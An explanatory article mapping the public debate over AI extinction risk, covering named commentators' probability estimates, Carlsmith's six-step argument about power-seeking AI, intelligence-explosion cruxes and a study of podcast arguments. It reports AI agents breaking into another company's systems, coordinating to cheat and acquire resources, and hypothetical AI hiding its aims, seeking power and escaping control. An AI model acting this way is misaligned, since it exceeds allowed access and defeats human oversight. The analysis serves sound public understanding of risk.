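# Public Debates about AI Danger as Expert Disagreement: How to Map and Weigh the Claims of Named Commentators

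## What is the public argument about AI danger, and who is taking part?

The public argument about AI danger concerns whether artificial intelligence more capable than people would escape human control, what would then happen to humanity, and how soon companies could build such AI. Computer scientists, company founders, philosophers, novelists and journalists all take part. Some expect human extinction, possibly within years. Others, including a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, do not worry about it at all.

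Specialists argued about the danger of AI for years before most of the public noticed. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field.

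The audience for this argument grew abruptly in September 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces the surge to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from its rival Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend (alignment science), replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing the technology. By September 15, American public radio had aired *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), a segment on whether and how AI could wipe out humanity.

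### The vocabulary

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that it will rain thinks there is a 10% chance of rain.

*p(doom)* is a person's credence that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), whose title comes from a phrase by the researcher Samuel Marks, Sebastian Benthall asks what could possibly be similarly bad. The complaint is fair, because only some speakers would call it doom if everyone lived on under the permanent control of machines. Two people can therefore give the same number but fear different outcomes.

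*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI more capable than the best human experts in essentially every field. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls both terms "very slippery". She notes that even people who doubt the danger now expect AGI in ten years, five years, or "negative two months", the last meaning that AGI had already arrived by one person's definition.

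*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. The loop speeds up if each round's gains exceed the growing difficulty of the next, and otherwise it dies away. If the gains far exceed the difficulty, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in AI ability.

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. People usually quote only the median. A median of 2040 means the speaker thinks the milestone is as likely to come before 2040 as after. A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together two researchers who disagree about the danger, and suggested at the outset that timelines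 were a big crux between them.

*Superforecasters* are people selected for high measured accuracy on past forecasting questions, mostly about world events. That record does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI. Dan Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

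### The commentators

Williams, a philosopher, also sorts commentators roughly into two groups. Those with what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, superintelligence soon after, and a transformed world soon after that. Those he calls "responsible" sceptics accept that AI is improving fast but expect all three steps to be slower, patchier or smaller. Both labels describe the expected speed and scale of change, so people who share a label may still disagree about whether the outcome will be deadly. Some prominent commentators fit neither group.

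Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He and his colleague Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Bensinger and colleagues write that MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

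Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is if anything more pessimistic. He argues that no AI system deployed so far has been completely reliable, and that a failure in a future system could be catastrophic.

Daniel Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of rapid AI progress. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that people will probably lose control of AI soon afterwards unless AI companies slow down substantially.

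Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human ratings, and later ran safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he argued that companies should pause some of their research until they can protect the results from theft.

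Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. He wants a pause in AI development now.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, but he agrees that society needs a plan rather than business as usual.

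Ramez Naam is a futurist and science fiction writer with a good early record on solar power. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the AI self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and says he could be wrong.

Arvind Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to evaluate AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is like a separate species. In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended that framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement overturns it.

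Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the claim that AI will kill all humans by 2030, but says that AI already does harm and that the concentration of power in a few companies is itself highly dangerous.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three not deeply concerned about AI danger. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist for his own company, AMI Labs, where he is developing "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. He considers the large language models behind today's chatbots a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

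### How far apart they are

Three articles published on successive days in October 2026 give an idea of how widely commentators differ on the risk of human extinction from AI. On October 1, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On October 2, *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported Yampolskiy's estimate for the coming century. On October 3, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

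These estimates cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. Hubinger's "above 10%" is for one decade, while Yampolskiy's 99.9% is for a century. If the risk were the same in every decade, which is unrealistic, 99.9% over a century would mean about 50% per decade, because halving the chance of survival ten times leaves roughly one in a thousand. A risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On this assumption the two men still disagree, but by much less than their original figures suggest.

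*Mapping* a claim means recording who made it, when, about which event and under which conditions. Here are four of the figures above and below, mapped:

| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Credence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, reported October 2, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | a century | none stated | 99.9% | IBTimes UK |
| Irving, October 3, 2026 | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | no end date | none stated | about 50% | Irving |
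| Hubinger, September 9, 2026 | AI kills all humans | a decade | none stated | above 10% | Marcus |
| Christiano, November 16, 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | a year | none | about 10% | Patel |

Christiano's row gives a 10% chance of takeover, which is not the same as extinction, so it is not a p(doom) in Hubinger's sense. The figure also allows for the possibility that developers take precautions, and he said the risk would be significantly higher if they went full speed ahead. In the same conversation he gave a third figure, a chance of about one in three that superintelligence will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. That is a *conditional forecast*, a probability given that something else happens, and it is about a technology rather than a disaster. Reporting only that "Christiano says one in three" would misrepresent his claim, even though the number is correct.

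The same person's estimates can also vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton suggesting 10% over the next 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, but also putting "the existential threat" at more than 50% in April 2024, without giving a timeframe. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo began by correcting him, saying that he expects loss of control, and only if the companies do not slow down.

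### Why this is not like two doctors disagreeing

The public argument about AI danger lacks nearly everything that helps two doctors resolve a disagreement about a lump. The doctors can order a biopsy, and they know from thousands of earlier patients how often such lumps are malignant. They trained in the same discipline, neither gains much from being right, and the studies they cite have been peer reviewed.

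AI has never destroyed or disempowered humanity, so there is no past frequency to base forecasts on, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Irving expects the basic disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

No single discipline covers the question. Marcus argues that Coxon's three years inside the AI companies qualify him to report what their employees believe, but that people there have no special knowledge of how the wider world works, and that those who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about war. Even an event that has already happened can involve several fields. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the enclosures meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed".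 On his account, the break-in was a security failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe that summer's agents as breaking loose and coordinating in swarms to cheat and acquire resources. Poor security and the agents' own behavior could both have contributed, and it takes more than one kind of expert to judge how much each did.

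Several commentators also have money or reputation at stake. LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own venture while he warned of a bubble at rival laboratories, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. Erdil works for one leading developer and Christiano sits on the board of another. Irving's organisation exists because of the problem he warns about, and Yudkowsky has a book on sale. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced a book for 2027 and renamed their newsletter after their thesis.

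Each side cites the other's interests against it. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that young employees who resign with a warning get to feel virtuous and important, and already have their stock options. Coxon had insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and Marcus agrees that it is sincere, though he thinks it is misplaced. Such interests are worth recording, but they do not neatly divide the commentators, since both the alarmed and the doubtful include people paid by AI companies.

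The argument takes place more in podcasts, newsletters, social media and open letters than in journals. Yampolskiy gave his 99.9% figure in *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, a members-only video from VladTV, an outlet that also covers hip hop. After Patel published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, one reader asked whether he had a real job, and Patel (2026) opened his reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, with that question. These venues have no referees to make commentators define the event they are predicting or state the period their prediction covers. But the exchanges are quick, and a good interviewer can get a speaker to add a condition or correct a claim in seconds, as happened with both Christiano and Kokotajlo.

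*Weighing* a claim means deciding how far it should move someone else's credence. That depends on the evidence behind it, on whether the speaker knows about that particular question, and on whether several speakers are repeating one argument. It also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Hubinger's post is strong evidence that senior people at Anthropic fear extinction, but much weaker evidence that extinction is coming. Numerical estimates also differ in how much support they need. Irving disclaims any precision and uses 50% to signal that several basic debates remain unresolved. Yampolskiy's 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1, leaves almost no room for any of those debates to come out the other way, so it needs far stronger support.

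## Into which separate questions does the argument divide?

A single p(doom) combines several forecasts, and people who argue over one usually have a policy in mind as well. Taken apart, the argument runs through these questions:

1. How soon will companies have AI that outdoes people at the work that brings power, such as science, engineering and strategy?
2. Will that AI speed up AI research so much that progress feeds on itself?
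3. Will people be able to control such systems?
4. If control fails somewhere, can people notice, contain the failure and recover?
5. What will companies and governments actually do along the way?
6. What ought they to do?

Every item except the last asks what will happen. The last also depends on what people value, so no forecast can settle it alone.

Commentators who sound like allies often disagree on one of these questions. *Transcript*, by the forum user gustaf (2026), records a conference debate in August 2026 that Yudkowsky and Irving opened by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and showing with the height of a hand how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky began with control, saying he expects that making superintelligence safe is beyond today's human institutions, or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, yet puts the chance that everyone dies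 at about 50%, so the two share much of the alarm but differ sharply over how hard the technical problem is.

Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI divide their case into five claims. They argue that AI has no ceiling at human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, that building superintelligence would therefore be lethally dangerous, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. A reader could accept the first four claims and still doubt that governments would act in time.

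### Multiplying the steps

Some of these questions arise only if an earlier one goes a certain way, since nobody can lose control of a system that doesn't exist. To combine them, multiply conditional probabilities. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". P(B | A) is the probability of B if A has happened, which may differ a lot from the probability of B as things look today.

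The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known use of this formula on AI danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered one route to disaster by 2070. It starts with what he called "APS" systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what gaining power over people would get them). The worry is that some would seek power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives.

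| Premise, by 2070 | Credence, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
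| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. His 40% on the difficulty of control reflects uncertainty. He thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that testing should expose many problems, but that a system might hide its aims, or competition might push companies to deploy it anyway. On the step from damage to disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control.

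These figures are out of date, because Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 raising his overall estimate to above 10%. Faster AI progress can't easily explain the whole change. If APS systems were certain to arrive and his other numbers stayed the same, the product would rise only to about 8% (0.051 ÷ 0.65). So he probably became more worried about at least one later step too, or about routes outside the six premises, for which he first suggested adding a percentage point or two.

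He also warned against relying on the figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He hoped to lay out the argument so that people could disagree productively.

How Carlsmith divided the argument is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to its own list of claims, which it describes as closely related but not identical. The review has a separate claim about situational awareness, which means an AI system knows that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. Two people's numbers for "control" are comparable only if both have divided the argument in the same way.

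### Where values come in

Carlsmith's 95% is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be if people had already lost power. Someone might be optimistic about a future run by AI systems, perhaps because the systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some human aims. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but he objects to AI systems forcing that arrangement on people.

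Hendrycks (2026) claims in *Suicidal Compassion* that not everyone in the argument shares even that objection. He accuses some utilitarians (people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce) at AI companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and being liable to risk human extinction to get it. Whether he is right about them is a factual question, but someone could hold the view he describes, agree with every forecast of an alarmed commentator, and not regard the result as a disaster.

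Deciding what to do therefore takes more than a probability. Let p be the risk of catastrophe, r the share of that risk a precaution would remove, and c the cost of the precaution as a fraction of what the catastrophe would destroy. On a simple cost-benefit test, the precaution is worth taking if p × r is greater than c. Suppose one person puts the risk at 15% and another at 1.5%, and both think a pause in AI development would halve it. The pause is then worth 7.5% of the loss to the first person and 0.75% to the second, so both should want a pause that costs 0.5%, but only the first should want one that costs 2%.

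The value of r is another forecast, about whether a pause would work. The value of c depends on how someone compares harms such as delayed medicines with the loss of all future generations. People who agree on the total risk can also want opposite remedies, because they fear different causes of catastrophe. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties, which may help against some dangers but worsens the danger that a few people use AI to concentrate power. Distributing the models widely reduces that danger but may worsen the others.

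### Finding the step that explains a gap

Suppose the 15% and the 1.5% come from chains with three steps each. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Person A | Person B | A ÷ B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives by the stated date | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 60% |
| People lose control of it, given that it arrives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| They do not recover, given that they lose control | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 40% |
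| Product | 0.15 | 0.015 | 10 | 100% |

The three ratios multiply to ten (4 × 1 × 2.5), so their base-10 logarithms add up to 1. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.6 and that of 2.5 is about 0.4, so the disagreement about arrival accounts for about 60% of the gap and the disagreement about recovery for about 40%. Discussing control would not bring these two people any closer, because they already agree on it.

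With ordinary subtraction, the share of the gap between A's and B's estimates that comes from arrival depends on the order in which A adopts B's views. If A adopts B's view on arrival first, A's estimate falls from 0.15 to 0.0375, which covers 83% of the gap. If A adopts B's view on recovery first, adopting B's view on arrival afterward covers only 33%. On the log scale, the order makes no difference.

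The calculation fails if anyone gives a step a probability of zero. It also makes differences between very worried people look small. A 99% risk of disaster is only a tenth larger than a 90% risk, but the corresponding chances of survival, 1% and 10%, differ tenfold, so it is better to compare pessimists' estimates of survival. A large ratio shows only where two people disagree, and they still have to find out why.

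### Kokotajlo and Erdil: the self-improvement loop, and what AIs will want

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met on Patel's podcast in November 2026, they agreed on more than Patel had expected. Erdil said their main disagreement was about the *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion that needs no new chips. In this scenario, AI researchers would find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. If this feedback loop ran for long enough before stalling, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

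This question does not fit the chain as one more link, because AI could escape control without any explosion. It works better as a fork. If E is an explosion and D is a disaster:

P(D) = P(E) × P(D | E) + P(not E) × P(D | not E)

Suppose, for illustration, that Kokotajlo and Erdil both put the risk of disaster at 50% with an explosion and 10% without one. With credences in the explosion of 55% for Kokotajlo and 15% for Erdil, Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate is 32% (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1) and Erdil's is 16%. Kokotajlo's estimate is then twice Erdil's, although his credence in the explosion is nearly four times as high.

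Their other crux was how AIs would treat people if the AIs were far more numerous and far smarter, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. If the more optimistic of the two found this reassuring enough to halve both conditional risks, his total would also halve. With these invented figures, how AIs will treat people matters exactly as much as the question about the explosion, although it gets much less attention.

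Kokotajlo's correction of Patel's introduction also changes where his claim fits in the argument. He forecasts that, without a substantial slowdown, misaligned AIs (AIs with aims people did not intend) will probably be running things within a couple of years. To get the probability of extinction, one would have to multiply the probability of that loss of control by the chance that nobody slows down and by the chance that losing control ends in everyone's death. With invented values of 60%, 70% and 50% for these three probabilities, the result is 21%, plus whatever risk remains if the companies do slow down.

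They were closer on policy. Both called for a plan and thought the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause. These views were consistent even if he accepted a substantial risk, since a pause has drawbacks and its benefits depend on its timing.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies diminishing returns as the main force against runaway self-improvement. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work.

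Naam argues that diminishing returns are far too strong for an explosion to be imminent. He estimates that the loop falls short by a factor of five to ten. On the simplest reading, this means that each gain in ability produces a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large, so the gains soon die out. In support, he argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that ideas get harder to find, and that real research is harder than benchmarks. He also says that in September 2026 he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

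That last argument has since weakened. As Williams reports, the evaluation organisation METR found in November that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. Naam had asked for better data, and this is a bigger contribution from AI than his picture suggests. It does not refute him, because AI can double the speed of research once without each speed-up leading to another as large.

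On the other side, Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. His argument depends on AI research being easy to check. A computer can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and AI improves quickly wherever it can check its own work. Cindy Wu objected that someone must first define a measure that can't be gamed, and that this is most of the job. Patel replied that several good measures already exist and that advances in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks, as happened with the transformer, which was invented for translation and is now the design behind today's language models.

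He also had an answer for people who think data will run out. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering it and producing synthetic text, and AI could take over that work. This is a fair reply about the text used to train language models, but it is less convincing about skills that people learn only by dealing with the physical world or with each other.

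Outcomes between a fizzle and an explosion are mathematically possible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. To become infinite, each cycle of self-improvement must take less time than the last, with the time shrinking rapidly towards zero. Any stage with a fixed minimum length, such as a training run, would rule this out. But people could lose control of an AI system without infinite growth, so Ord's result weakens the case for the most extreme predictions more than the case for danger.

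In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson write that AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and argue for publishing it. This crux is therefore unusual in the AI debate, since some people may already be able to resolve much of it.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the question of an intelligence explosion deserves such a central place. He wrote in his introduction to the essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears is about an explosion, and that he increasingly thinks this is the wrong discussion. He is drawing attention to the branch of the fork without an explosion. If the risk there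 is also high, proving Naam right would be little reassurance.

### Kokotajlo and Narayanan: from capability to power

Kokotajlo's earlier debate with Narayanan, in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), centered on a different step. Narayanan described four stages by which a technology changes society. Researchers invent a capability, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with it, and finally, in the slowest stage, business models, laws and norms adapt. He therefore expected 2027 to look more or less like 2025, with larger changes building up over decades.

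Kokotajlo surprised Narayanan by agreeing with him about 2027. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI advances very fast inside the companies that year, but the economy outside looks much the same until the visible transformation begins in 2028. An ordinary-looking 2027 would therefore not show which of them is right. They disagree about what happens after superintelligence. Kokotajlo expected the economy to be fully automated within about a year, whereas he took Narayanan's view to imply about 20 years.

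Narayanan also disputed the idea of superintelligence. In chess, computing power limits people, so a computer can far outperform them. But he argued that most work is more like writing, which has limits that running an AI 50 times faster would not remove. Readers disagree about what good writing is, some knowledge comes only from experiments on real people, and any text can be only so persuasive.

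Kokotajlo replied that his definition only requires AI to be somewhat better than the best humans at every important task, even if it could never get much better than that. Narayanan asked why anything would then speed up dramatically. Kokotajlo pointed to AI research, where his team had estimated a 25-fold speedup. One method was to ask researchers how much slower their work would go with less computing power. The team then imagined AI researchers working 30 times faster than people but with only a thirtieth of the computing power for each unit of work.

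He had no such estimate for the rest of the economy. He reasoned that the best people in a field often take half or a quarter of the time that ordinary professionals need, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay just above the best human so far. He also cited how quickly American car factories switched to building planes in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligences could be three to five times faster still, with governments cutting regulations for fear of losing a race. This part of his case is weaker than the part about AI research, because he assumes that governments will act as they did in wartime and infers how fast a whole economy can change from how fast talented people work.

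In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the engineer George Hotz puts the doubt more bluntly: "You cannot take over the world with tokens." (Tokens are the pieces of text a language model produces.) He has helped make a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and remembers wrong parts, failed components and a three-week wait for the boat from China. A chip takes three months to make, however clever its designer is. Hotz still thinks that machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

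These are good reasons to expect delay, but they are less reassuring about whether humans would keep control, because an AI system need not build everything itself. Carlsmith lists hacking, money, persuasion and hired human labor among the possible routes to power, and adds that a system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling things people want. If companies and governments hand their factories and decisions over to AI because it manages them better, the handover could take decades and still be hard to reverse. But decades would also give people many chances to notice and correct problems, which is partly why Carlsmith doubted that misaligned AI would succeed on a large scale.

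### Direction, speed and scale

Williams observes that each claim in the superintelligence perspective combines a direction with a speed and a scale. He argues that the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. He cites a measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

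Erdil differs from Kokotajlo mainly on speed. Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040, so Kokotajlo's probability for that date can be at most twice his. Their gap on the intelligence explosion was wider over a three-year horizon. A long horizon therefore removes much of their disagreement about capability and leaves the disagreement about how AIs will treat people.

Speed still matters when everyone agrees on direction. Carlsmith points out that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from small failures before large ones arrive, so someone who expects slower progress should also lower their estimate of the chance that control fails permanently. Scale alone can settle the question. If Narayanan is right that AI will keep running into limits only a little above human ability, AI could continue in the direction Williams describes without ever being able to overpower anyone.

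### Does multiplying steps make danger look too small?

Yudkowsky has long argued that estimates built like Carlsmith's are too low. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put the chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky called the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which a forecaster lists many stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and arrives at a tiny product. For example, six stages at even odds multiply to 1.6%.

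One cause is using the wrong probabilities. Yudkowsky explains, in a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that the chance of Trump surviving a late stage should assume he has already won every earlier one. By then, a forecaster would have learned that his support was much stronger than it looked in August. Even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised. The same applies to AI. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the warnings and safeguards have failed, and the estimated chance of worse to come should reflect that.

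Another cause is reluctance to give any stage a very high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75% in late March 2016, which implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident to a cautious forecaster. But a person who never gives any step more than 90% can bring the estimated probability of anything below 10% by dividing it into 22 steps.

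Carlsmith answered these objections in his original report. He wrote that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that an argument with few steps can conceal this. He conceded that his figure was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. As a check, he merged the six premises into three, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, about the same as before. He also restated the premises as reasons why things would go well. These checks are weaker than they look, because he made all the estimates himself and was trying to keep them consistent, as he admitted. A better test would give the short and long versions of the argument to different people.

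The charge also raises the question of how anyone could reach a very high estimate. To get 90% from six premises, each would need a credence of about 98% on average. Anyone that confident must either be nearly sure of every premise or deny that disaster requires them all. Soares (2022) denies it in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and argues that survival, rather than ruin, has many requirements. Someone must solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds the AI must be run well enough to handle it safely, and there must be a workable strategy for using the AI to prevent anyone else from causing destruction. If three such requirements each had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of survival would be 12.5% and the chance of ruin 87.5%.

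Soares's argument depends on its claim that every requirement is necessary. If a safe outcome could come about in other ways, for example because governments stop the technology for decades, the figure for survival is a lower bound, as Carlsmith's figure for disaster was. Reluctance to give any step a high probability also makes survival look too unlikely here, whereas in Carlsmith's argument it made disaster look too unlikely.

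Listing alternative routes to disaster can mislead as well. A forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, calls this the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Giving twenty independent routes a modest-looking 5% each implies a 64% chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the true figure for each were 1%, that chance would be 18%. The routes may also not be independent. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could quickly outperform people through any of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. That is a good reason to think no single obstacle will stop it, but all of those advantages depend on researchers being able to build such AI at all.

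Estimating the probability of both disaster and a good outcome is a useful check. Someone who thinks disaster needs three steps, and gives each 50%, gets 12.5%. If asked what a good outcome needs, the same person might list three other steps, give each of those 50%, and get 12.5% again. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 25%, so some of the steps must be more likely than the person said, or less necessary.

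## What do studies of the participants find they disagree about?

Kokotajlo and Erdil found their cruxes by talking to each other. Most commentators never get that chance, so researchers have looked for the points of disagreement in other ways. One team compared what hundreds of guests said on the same podcast, another paid people on opposite sides to argue for two months, and others sent out surveys.

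### Comparing arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. The interviews typically last two to three hours, long enough for guests to give reasons as well as opinions. LeCun, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky have all appeared on the podcast.

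They used language models to summarise everything each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. The models also filled in premises that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 checked both answers against the source and produced a final version. This yielded 1,943 conclusions.

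On existential risk, 87 of the conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, leaving 9,182. The models then classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as conflicting, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The same test found a conflict in only 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about AI and human relationships, so optimists and pessimists about extinction are less likely to be arguing about different things.

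For each conflicting pair, the models looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a *root* if it did not depend on any other, and a *derivative* if it would disappear once a root was settled. They also sorted the disagreements into five types:

| Type of premise | Example | Expected share | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
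| Causal claim | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluation | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof (the investor Marc Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation, not science (Andreessen) | about 5.5% | about 4% |

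The expected share assumes that disagreements fall on premises at random, so a type of premise that makes up 30% of two people's arguments would also make up 30% of their disagreements. Optimists and pessimists disagree more often than expected about what will happen and what causes what, and less often about how things stand now.

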